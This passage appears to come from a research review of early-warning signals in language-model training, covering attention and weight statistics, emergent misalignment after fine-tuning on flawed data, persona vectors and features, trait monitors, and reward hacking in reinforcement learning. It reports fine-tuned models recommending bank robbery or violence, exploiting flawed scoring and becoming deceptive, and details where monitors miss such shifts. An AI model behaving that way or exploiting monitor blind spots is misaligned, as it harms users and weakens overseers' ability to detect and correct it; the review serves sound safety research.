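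Chen and colleagues also tested whether grammatical ability depends on the attention change. When they added a penalty that suppressed grammatical attention throughout training, neither change clearly occurred. After 100,000 steps, the model chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary BERT. When they shifted the timing of the attention change, the grammar change still followed it. But across 25 published BERT runs with different seeds, the attention score did not correlate with the grammar score. Developers could use the attention change as a sign that grammatical ability is about to develop, but not to predict how good it will be.

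The experiment also suggests that a developer who changes the training settings as soon as an alarm goes off might do more damage than one who saves a checkpoint and runs more tests. Under the penalty, BERT went through a different transition at about step 6,000. Lifting the penalty during that transition produced the worst models on every measure, while lifting it at step 3,000 gave a slightly lower loss after 100,000 steps than ordinary training did.

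### Changes in the weights alone

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for stages of training without using test questions. They summarised each checkpoint by 14 statistics of the weights, including their average, spread and norm. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical values of the statistics, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The fitted model gives the sequence of states that each training run passes through, so different runs can be compared.

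In the map of five published BERT runs with different seeds, the runs split into two routes. The average weight moved in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the other three, before converging on about 0.000037 in all five. The loss fell at roughly the same rate in every run, so it did not show the split. Other researchers had found that BERT models trained with different seeds vary in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two routes might be related to these differences, but did not test this.

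Hu and colleagues' strongest numerical result comes from 40 small networks that learned modular addition. The share of time a run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variance in how long it took to generalise. They state that this is not forecasting, because the shares are calculated from the whole run. A run that generalises late also spends longer in the states before generalisation, so we should expect some of this relationship anyway.

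*Basic facts about language models during training*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, examined Pythia models with about 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using one run per size and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The weights start out normally distributed. At about step 20,000 of 140,000, the distribution of the main attention weights changed quite suddenly to a shape closer to a logistic distribution, in which about one value in 700 is more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with about one in 16,000 in a normal distribution.

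The change occurred at a similar step in every model size the researchers studied. The gradient distribution in one model also changed at about that step, and the weight norms of the feed-forward layers peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000. But the researchers did not connect any of this to a change in behaviour, so they identified no new ability that these signals could have preceded. They suspect that the learning rate schedule caused some of the changes around step 20,000. If so, an alarm based on these statistics might only detect a change that the developers had scheduled.

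### How many directions the representations use

A layer's activity can vary along many independent directions or mostly along a few. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked this in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion, using one run of each. They ran 15,000 passages of text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activity at the final token. They then calculated

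effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it is only 1.38, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

Pretraining had three phases. The effective rank fell quickly while the learning rate was still rising, then grew two- to threefold, and then declined again. The loss and the gradient norm fell almost steadily, so neither showed these phases.

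The switch from growth to decline coincided with a change in what the Pythia models could do. During the growth phase, their predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short word sequences in the training text, and this match peaked near the end of the phase. At about the same time, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, began to rise suddenly, with most of the improvement coming during the decline phase. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved throughout both phases.

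This association was also identified in hindsight, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. They don't give a lead time in training steps. A developer would recognise the peak only after the effective rank had been falling for a while, and even then could not be sure it was the last peak. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the rank rose and fell again late in pretraining, so an alarm for a falling rank could have gone off more than once.

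The phases may not be specific to new abilities either. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced all three in a simple linear classifier, but only when some classes were more common than others and the classifier had fewer internal dimensions than classes. The classifier learned the common classes first and later fitted the rare ones into directions it was already using. Language models normally meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions. We should therefore expect similar phases in most pretraining runs, whichever abilities develop.

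Li, Agrawal and colleagues also tested Pythia-1B with only its ten strongest directions of variation kept. Its accuracy on the science questions dropped from 83.8% to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Removing the strongest directions instead had little effect. Much of what the model needed was in weaker directions, so a signal that tracks only the strongest direction, such as Yang's clustering ratio, could miss a change there.

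Li, Agrawal and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through three stages of training after pretraining. The effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and again during training on pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's performance on competition mathematics had improved with 16 attempts per problem but worsened with 256. They interpret this as the model producing a narrower range of solutions.

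A falling effective rank is therefore normal in one stage but would be unusual in another, so a developer would need a separate baseline for each stage. This study provides only one run for estimating those baselines.

### Expert routing in a 7-billion-parameter model

Mixture-of-experts models offer an internal signal that takes less compute to collect, because a program can log which subnetworks, or experts, the router chooses. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) used these choices to monitor OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. The study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers one pretraining run with ten evenly spaced checkpoints.

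A passage's pathway is the sequence of experts chosen for it, layer by layer. Li, Fan and Zhou calculated two measures of these pathways on training passages whose loss had already levelled off. The first is the number of edits needed to turn one passage's pathway into another's, so the pathways 3–1–4 and 3–2–4 are one edit apart. The second is how similar the chosen experts are from each layer to the next. The pathways of different passages kept becoming more alike after the loss levelled off, and the choice of experts became more consistent from layer to layer.

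Test scores in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge also improved after the loss on related training passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for groups of passages whose loss levelled off later. Li, Fan and Zhou call this "local grokking". As in grokking, test performance improves late, but OLMoE trained on most of its text only about once, rather than memorising a few thousand sums over many repetitions. The loss on a passage can be low before the model has trained on it, because the model has learned from similar text.

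The routing measures could save developers money by avoiding the instruction fine-tuning that a pretraining checkpoint usually needs before it can be tested properly. Li, Fan and Zhou report strong correlations between these measures and the test scores. But any two quantities that rise throughout training will correlate strongly over ten checkpoints. The numbers from 1 to 10 and their squares, for instance, have a correlation of 0.97. A better test would be whether the measures predict the next score more accurately than the trend in past scores does.

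The analysis also depends on knowing how the run ended. A passage counts as memorised once its loss stays low and close to its value at the final checkpoint. The researchers mostly studied test questions that the model consistently answered correctly by the end of pretraining. A false-alarm test would need questions the model never learned to answer, to check whether pathways also become more alike when no new ability follows. Checkpoints were about a tenth of the run apart, so the study could not detect a lead time shorter than that.

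### Are the jumps real or a product of the score?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small language models and cannot be predicted by extrapolating from them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady progress look sudden. When they replotted results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth, although they accepted that some jumps could be real. Their argument was about model size, but it applies equally to scores plotted against training time.

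On one chess test, only large models could find a move that gives immediate checkmate. But Chen and colleagues note that, among smaller models, the ability to suggest legal moves steadily improved with size. Tracking legal moves would have shown progress that did not appear in the checkmate score.

Chen and colleagues checked whether their own results had this problem. They replaced the attention score with the amount of attention on the correct words, and the grammar score with

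p / (p + q)

where p and q measure the probability the model gives to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence. If this ratio rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the ordinary score for that pair jumps from wrong to right, while the continuous score changes by only 0.02. Both changes remained abrupt on the continuous scores. They also remained when the researchers plotted them against how far the weights had moved, which makes it unlikely that the optimiser had simply started taking longer steps.

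The induction-head transition is also hard to attribute to scoring, because the loss and the in-context learning score are both continuous. Olsson and colleagues chose the 50th and 500th tokens for the score somewhat arbitrarily, but they found a similar change when they looked at how the loss varied across all token positions.

A study of a much smaller model provides weaker evidence. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, using five random seeds. They generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Several statistics changed sharply at about epochs 230–250, although the loss curve stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters,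 and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. These changes happened together, so the study does not identify a signal that changed first.

Hong and Hong argue that agreement between several continuous statistics makes a scoring artefact unlikely. But they count a word as correct only if every character is right, which is another all-or-nothing test. They also generally had the model write its most probable next character, so a small change in probability can switch the output from one character to another.

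Hong and Hong's main statistic is also less independent of the share of correct words than it seems. They divided the text into blocks of 21 words, counted the correct words in each block, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. They took a ratio near 1 to indicate randomness and a lower ratio to indicate hidden order. But if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the mean is 21p and the variance is 21p(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 − p. When 5% of words are correct, the ratio is 0.95 for correct words and 0.05 for incorrect ones. When 80% are correct, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.8. Hong and Hong report this reversal, but a rise in the share of correct words is enough to produce it. That rise may well have been abrupt, but the ratio adds little evidence that it was.

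Even a real jump may depend on the training set-up. When Hu and colleagues added normalisation layers and used smaller batches, their modular addition network learned the task about 30 times faster, and the long delay before generalisation almost disappeared.

If a jump comes only from how performance is scored, developers have a better chance of anticipating it by tracking the underlying probabilities. The change in behaviour could still be harmful. For example, a model that always takes its most probable action could start exploiting a flawed test as soon as doing so becomes slightly more probable than making an honest attempt.

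### Different seeds and the problem of false alarms

Repeated runs can show whether a change always comes at the same step. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from small models.

| Setting | Runs with different seeds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, grammatical attention (Chen and colleagues) | 3 | Consistent, near the start of a loss drop at steps 20,000–30,000 |
| Published BERT runs with a slightly different set-up (Chen and colleagues) | 5 | Within the first 20,000 steps in all runs, but with too few checkpoints for an exact date |
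| Character-level transformer (Hong and Hong) | 5 | About epochs 230–250 |
| Modular addition (Hu and colleagues) | 40 | Some runs generalised thousands of epochs before others |
| Image classifier without its usual stabilising features (Hu and colleagues) | 40 | On average, 3,530 steps on one route and 7,260 on another |

The timing in the last two rows became much more consistent when Hu and colleagues used more stable designs. In the image classifier, the routes separated near the start of training, so a run's route could be used to forecast whether it will be slow. But the researchers drew the map from complete runs and did not test it as an early warning on new ones.

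Consistent timing makes a change easier to predict but a warning signal harder to evaluate. If every BERT run changes at about step 20,000, an alarm set for step 19,000 would catch every case without measuring anything about the network. A useful signal has to do better than a fixed-step alarm on runs where the timing varies.

The studies of OLMo-2, OLMoE and Pythia used only one run of each model. The Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order, so an unusual batch of text or a scheduled change could affect them all at a similar step. Agreement between sizes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent runs.

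One or a few runs cannot give a useful false-alarm rate even if the alarm makes no mistakes. Suppose an alarm stays silent in n independent runs that contain no change. At 95% confidence, the true probability of a false alarm in such a run could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 95% for one run, 63% for three, 45% for five and about 7% for 40. A developer would need 59 uneventful runs with no false alarms to get it below 5%. The same calculation applies to misses, so an alarm that preceded the change in all three BERT runs could still miss up to 63% of such changes.

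Most of these studies had no runs without the change. Every ordinary transformer with at least two layers in Olsson and colleagues' study developed induction heads. The single-layer models did not, but their design is too different for them to be good controls. Three or 30 runs that all contain the change can help estimate the miss rate, but not the number of false alarms per run.

A developer can avoid separate control runs by counting false alarms per 10,000 steps within one long run. But successive readings are closely related, so 100,000 readings provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent tests. The developer would also need a complete list of the changes that occurred. Chen and colleagues found that average loss can fall smoothly while a model improves abruptly on particular kinds of text. If an alarm went off during such an improvement and nobody had tested that kind of text,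 the developer would count a correct alarm as false.

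## Fine-tuning experiments that produce misaligned models

Fine-tuning experiments can provide the control runs that most pretraining studies lack, and they concern alignment directly. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow flawed data, such as bad advice about cars, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Experimenters can produce this shift on demand, test the model every few training steps, and train a control copy on correct answers to the same questions.

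In these experiments, gradient norms jumped when the training data changed but gave no clear warning of misbehaviour. Measurements of particular directions in a model's internal activity tracked misbehaviour closely, but they usually crossed their threshold at the same time as the behaviour, not before it.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers to car maintenance questions. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The original GPT-4o had suggested freelance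 work. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one run. Smaller models can also become misaligned, but training on bad medical or financial advice causes this more readily than training on insecure code.

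In those seven runs, the models had reached an average of 93% of their final level on the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. An alarm set at 90% would have gone off before misalignment in five of the seven, but it would also have gone off in the 17 runs without misalignment, because every run eventually passes 90% of its own final level. A developer also wouldn't know the final level until the run ended.

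### Gradient norms when the data changes

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, recorded gradient norms while they repeatedly misaligned and realigned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Their training data contained 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model on the risky answers for about 700 steps, then on the safe answers for about 700, then on the risky ones again. For this training they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters.

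The gradient norm jumped at both switches and was lower on the safe answers. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model may resist misalignment, so risky answers require larger updates.

A simpler explanation for the jumps is that the dataset changed, even if the model had not. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss on the first dataset is (w − 3)². Once training has brought w to 3, the slope is zero. If the loss on the second dataset is (w − 1)², switching datasets raises the slope, and therefore the gradient norm, to 4 before the weight has moved. A developer who planned the switch learns nothing from the jump, although it might help to catch flawed data that entered the training set by accident. The experiment did not include a switch between two harmless datasets, which would have shown how large a jump a harmless change produces.

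The lower gradient norm on safe data is also hard to interpret. The safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones, and averaging a gradient over more tokens can make it smaller. Rao and colleagues do not say whether they recorded the norms before or after matching the lengths.

Apart from the jumps at the switches, the gradient norm had one isolated spike near step 200, which did not correspond to a rise in misaligned answers. Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the weights of a small adapter turned sharply as a model became misaligned. To look for such a turn, Rao and colleagues took the adapter's position v at three moments and calculated

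turn = cosine of the angle between (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The measure is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and 1 if they go back the way they came. It uses the weights from five steps later, so it can detect a turn only after it has happened. It spiked near step 200 in the first risky phase, but not in the later phases. It also rose and fell repeatedly throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The comparison with behaviour is imperfect because the spike came from a run with a single small adapter, while the misalignment scores came from a run with larger ones.

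The answer lengths also affected the model's behaviour. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through another round of risky training. After Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match the risky ones, the second round of risky training misaligned the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment exists but may be less robust than earlier demonstrations suggested. This is a reason to match datasets closely when building an alarm, since a signal that appears to detect misalignment might be responding to length or style.

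### A predicted delay after the gradient peak

Arnold and Lörch reported in 2025 that behaviour during this kind of fine-tuning changed substantially later than the gradient norm peaked. If that delay were predictable, a developer could treat the peak as a warning. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, proposes a formula for it:

delay ∝ (log N) / κ

N is the number of basic representations the model uses before the change. κ is how strongly the model's compressed internal picture of its own state influences its further development. Doubling κ would halve the delay, and increasing N from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would double it. The formula has no constant of proportionality, so it does not give a number of steps.

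Truong's paper is theoretical and presents the formula as a conjecture. The formula takes its form from a law for delayed generalisation, but nobody has derived or tested it for fine-tuning. According to Truong, it would be refuted if the delay did not grow logarithmically with model capability or did not depend on the rank of the LoRA adapters. Truong assumes that this rank, the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change a weight matrix, controls κ.

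Truong also suggests applying small alignment interventions at successive checkpoints and measuring how long each one lasts. The duration should change abruptly at the behavioural transition. If it changed abruptly only at the gradient peak, the peak would be the transition itself and not a warning of it. The theory also predicts that the spectral heat capacity, the signal that Hennick and Corlouer calculate from losses that fluctuate together, should peak at a separately estimated threshold for κ. A clear gap would count against the theory.

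Truong estimates that the tests would take about one fine-tuning run, but checking the effect of rank and model capability would take several. This check would also require a way to measure κ in large models, which Truong lists as an open problem.

The gradient peak may not be reliable, since Rao and colleagues found no clear peak in a similar experiment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed. The peak could therefore mark the model adopting a new style, which can also happen in harmless fine-tuning. Testing this would require control runs on correct advice to see whether they produce the same peak.

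### Persona vectors

A more targeted approach is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a particular trait and track it through training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the pattern. Given a trait such as "evil" and a description of it, a program writes prompts that draw out evil and non-evil responses. The persona vector is the average activity during the evil responses minus the average during the non-evil ones.

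To monitor training, a developer can run fixed prompts through each checkpoint and calculate

shift = (average activity now − average activity at the start) · d

where d is the persona vector scaled to length 1. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activity (3, 1) during evil responses and (1, 1) during the others. The difference is (2, 0), so d is (1, 0). If the average on the fixed prompts later moves from (1, 1) to (2, 4), the shift is 1. The larger movement in the second neuron does not count, because it is unrelated to the trait. Each reading takes some forward passes and one multiplication per neuron.

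To check that the vectors affect behaviour, Anthropic added them to the activity of two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts. *Persona vectors* also describes the vectors as predicting a response in advance, but the prediction is made after the model reads a prompt and before it answers, not at an earlier training step. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the accompanying paper found a strong correlation between the shift during fine-tuning and the trait the model expressed. That supports using the vectors to measure a trait, but it does not show that the shift comes before the change in behaviour.

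Developers can get an earlier warning, before training starts, by applying the vectors to the training data if it already exists. Anthropic estimated how strongly individual samples from a large set of real chatbot conversations would push a model towards each trait. Models trained on the highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones. The method also flagged some samples that a language model judge had missed.

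### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for features that cause misbehaviour, without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder (the kind of helper network Yang trained on Pythia) with 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their activity increased. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see which made it misbehave.

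The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned copies behave better. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this result is partly circular because the researchers had selected the feature using many of the same models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which provides independent support.

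Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixes of good and bad answers, varying the share of bad answers while keeping the size of the dataset constant. When 5% of the answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was already much more active, although the score on the misalignment test was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature therefore responded to a smaller share of bad answers than behaviour did, but each reading came from a separate, finished model, so the experiment does not give a lead time in training steps.

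An alarm in the 5% run would not have been followed by any visible misalignment. A developer would have to decide whether the alarm was false or the test had missed something. The test could have missed something, because the feature also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on others.

Features can also become less active. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that declined most was linked to clear, practical advice. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models. A monitor could therefore track a fall in this feature as well as a rise in the toxic one. Each reading needs only a few dozen prompts, but someone first has to train an autoencoder for the model.

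### How the signals compared

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested several signals on the same runs. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA and took readings every 10 steps. Their own monitor tracks seven directions, calculated much like persona vectors, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, it runs 115 neutral prompts and records the shift along each direction. A statistical model fitted on four datasets then uses the seven shifts to predict the share of misaligned answers.

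A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to 72 test questions were misaligned. The table shows results for 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from three other datasets.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Adapter weight norm, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
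| Total size of the shift in activity | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Adapter weight norm, one total | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Nghiem and colleagues did not test the gradient norm. The loss and the total weight norm did better than chance but missed about half of the dangerous checkpoints. Recording the weight norm separately for each layer reduced the misses to 17.1% with almost no extra computation. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of three fitting methods, chosen by their results on the test runs. Adapter norms also tend to grow during training, and dangerous checkpoints come later in a run, so the norm may partly reflect how long the model has been trained.

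The seven directions had a low miss rate but rarely gave early warning. Once a run becomes misaligned, it usually produces many dangerous checkpoints, and each one the monitor flags lowers the miss rate, even if the first alarm came after the change. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead time was zero and the longest was 20 steps. If a warning has to come before the change, the monitor missed 20 of the 24 changes, or 83%.

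Even the four early alarms may be partly due to chance. A checkpoint is classed as dangerous when at least five of its 72 answers are misaligned, so a single answer can move the recorded onset by 10 steps. The choice of questions also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment is uneven across test questions. They could predict a fine-tuned model's scores on individual questions from the original model's activity on the same prompts. This might help developers choose test questions that reveal the change sooner.

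The false-alarm results look better. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, and none in the 12 runs that stayed safe. But those 12 runs all used the same dataset, number sequences with sinister associations, which hardly changed the models' internal activity. A harder test used questions about extreme sports, with reckless answers in one set of runs and sensible answers in the other. In two of the models, the sensible answers shifted internal activity 65% and 72% as far as the reckless ones. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. This is good evidence that it responds to the content of the training data and not just to how much the internal activity changes.

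### What a monitor needs to know in advance

The seven-direction monitor is quick to use because most of the work is in fitting it. Each reading takes 115 forward passes, and the model doesn't have to write any answers. To fit the monitor, Nghiem and colleagues tested 624 checkpoints with 72 questions each, so another model had to grade about 45,000 answers. Fitting also requires some dangerous checkpoints. When the researchers left out all the harmful advice and the extreme-sports data, three of the four models had three or fewer dangerous checkpoints left for fitting, and the monitors for those three models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test.

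A monitor fitted to one model may also fail on another. The standard version missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unchanged to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting did not make it reliable on them.

The training method also matters. When training could change all the weights instead of just the adapters, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Activity moved in nearly the same direction as before, but much faster. Other evidence suggests that the direction can change too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 32-billion-parameter model, in which LoRA training on insecure code moved activity towards a misaligned persona. Full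 training on the same data moved it slightly away from that persona, so an alarm for movement towards it would not have gone off.

A direction measured in a well-behaved model may also become less accurate as the model changes. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait differently when prompted with different personas. A monitor that relies on the direction could therefore be least reliable after the shift it is supposed to detect. Neutral prompts may miss misalignment that depends on context. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehave only when a prompt contains certain keywords or resembles the training data.

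General signals avoid some of these problems because nobody has to specify a trait, but they give less information about what has changed. In the extreme-sports test, a developer looking only at the size of the shift would have seen substantial shifts in harmless runs too. A general signal also needs a threshold, and choosing one usually requires examples of both harmless and harmful runs.

As a compromise, Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activity rose on the training data, without using the misalignment test. The toxic persona feature and three features linked to sarcasm were among the top 100. A developer could look through such a list for worrying features without specifying them in advance. In this experiment, though, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. After longer and more varied training,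 many more features would probably change for harmless reasons, and someone would have to work out which ones mattered.

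## Reinforcement learning runs: the onset of reward hacking and reward seeking

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the flawed data and knew when training on it began. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, including any that earn reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, so it can start to misbehave without anyone changing the data.

The averages in an ordinary training log are poor early signs of reward hacking, because a few hacked episodes barely move them. Monitors that read a model's internal activity have made few errors in flagging hacked answers. But they score answers that the model is already writing, so they don't forecast hacking.

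### What a reinforcement learning log contains

The main entry is the average reward. Many runs also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective for training on human preferences, which is to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model. For each answer the model writes, a program divides the answer's probability under the current weights by its probability under the starting weights and takes the logarithm, then averages the results over all answers. An answer that has become twice as likely has a logarithm of ln 2, or about 0.69. The setting β controls how strongly the run discourages drift.

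Logs also commonly include the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Like attention entropy, it is low when one option dominates. The other common entries are the average response length and the share of responses cut off at the length limit.

These measurements can all change when a model starts to exploit its scoring, but not always in the same direction. A coding model that learns a three-line trick for passing every test will write shorter, more predictable answers, so length and entropy fall. A model whose grader favours long answers will write longer ones. Reward rises in both cases, and also when the model is improving at the intended task.

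Measurements such as response length can also change during ordinary learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward designs for models that answer questions using a search tool. In the longest run, reward climbed while response length and the number of searches fell under the two designs that gave partial credit for overlapping words, but length and searches stayed high under the design that required an exact match. Whether an alarm for falling length went off would therefore have depended on the developer's choice of reward.

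### A smooth reward can hide a takeoff

Suppose every episode ends in an honest success, a hack or a failure, and the scorer gives 1 for a success or a hack and 0 for a failure. Let the odds of a hack start at about 1 in 1,000 and triple every 50 steps, while the average reward rises steadily.

| Step | Average reward | Hacked episodes | Honest successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.1% | 39.9% |
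| 50 | 0.46 | 0.3% | 45.7% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.9% | 51.1% |
| 150 | 0.58 | 2.6% | 55.4% |
| 200 | 0.64 | 7.5% | 56.5% |
| 250 | 0.70 | 19.6% | 50.4% |
| 300 | 0.76 | 42.2% | 33.8% |
| 350 | 0.82 | 68.6% | 13.4% |

The reward rises by 0.06 in every row, so its curve is a straight line. If we say hacking begins when it appears in 2% of episodes, it begins between steps 100 and 150. Honest successes keep rising until about step 200, so even a separate test of real ability would show improvement when hacking begins.

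In Anthropic's 2025 study of production coding environments, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that measured misalignment rose when reward hacking took off. An alarm that went off only once hacking was common would therefore be late for both the hacking and the broader misalignment.

### Is anything cheaper than reading the episodes?

A developer can have a second language model read a random sample of episodes. At a hacking rate of 2%, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one hack. In the example, a sample of that size would have a 36% chance at step 50 and a 74% chance at step 100. One hack doesn't prove that hacking is rising, but it shows a person what to look for. This method is the baseline for judging any signal that takes less compute.

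The average response length would not reveal the hacks at step 150. Suppose honest answers average 1,000 tokens and hacks average 200. The hacks would then lower the overall average by 21 tokens. If lengths have a standard deviation of 800 tokens and each step produces 64 answers, the average for one step has a standard error of about 100 tokens. Reducing that error to a third of the drop would take the answers from about 200 steps.

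Distance from the starting model has a similar weakness. In the example, the move towards hacking contributes only 0.06 to this distance at step 150, compared with 4.1 at step 350. Ordinary learning over hundreds of tokens could easily hide the smaller contribution.

The same log could be more useful if it recorded the spread of lengths as well as the average. If 0.5% of honest answers and all hacks are shorter than 250 tokens, the share of such short answers would rise fivefold, from 0.6% at the start to 3.1% at step 150. Tracking this share would take almost no extra computation, but it works only if hacks are unusually short.

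Forecasting would need a measurement that changes steadily before hacks become common. In the example, the log-odds of hacking rise by 1.1 every 50 steps from the start. A developer who could measure them at steps 0, 50 and 100 could draw a straight line and predict that hacking would pass 2% at about step 137. The developer could approximate this measurement by writing some exploits in advance and recording the probability that each checkpoint assigns to them, which takes only forward passes. But the developer would have to guess the exploit, and the example assumes that the log-odds grow steadily.

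Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can be regular enough to extrapolate. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training algorithms. A single dominant direction in the weight updates accounted for over 99% of the gains in reasoning, and the weights moved along it almost linearly. Extrapolating from early training kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times as fast.

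A developer could use the same extrapolation to build a rough version of the future model and test it for hacking. The forecast would then be based on that model's behaviour, so the developer would not need to interpret an indirect signal. However, the results so far concern reasoning scores, and a model that finds a new exploit late in training may leave the line that its earlier updates followed.

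### Monitors that read internal activity

The cluster separation index, which Miao and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks at a whole batch of answers. It uses the internal representations of a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A program groups the current model's answers into clusters, finds the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer by the starting model, and adds up

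cluster size × distance

A cluster of 50 answers at a distance of 2 adds 100 to the index. The index rises when many answers move into a region the starting model never used, which can happen when a model learns to exploit the reward model. A harmless new style could also raise it. Because the index is a sum over answers, its values are comparable only between batches of equal size.

Other monitors score one answer at a time. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained such monitors on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers to distinguish the two copies by their internal activations, and applied them to copies trained on mixtures of the two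 kinds of data.

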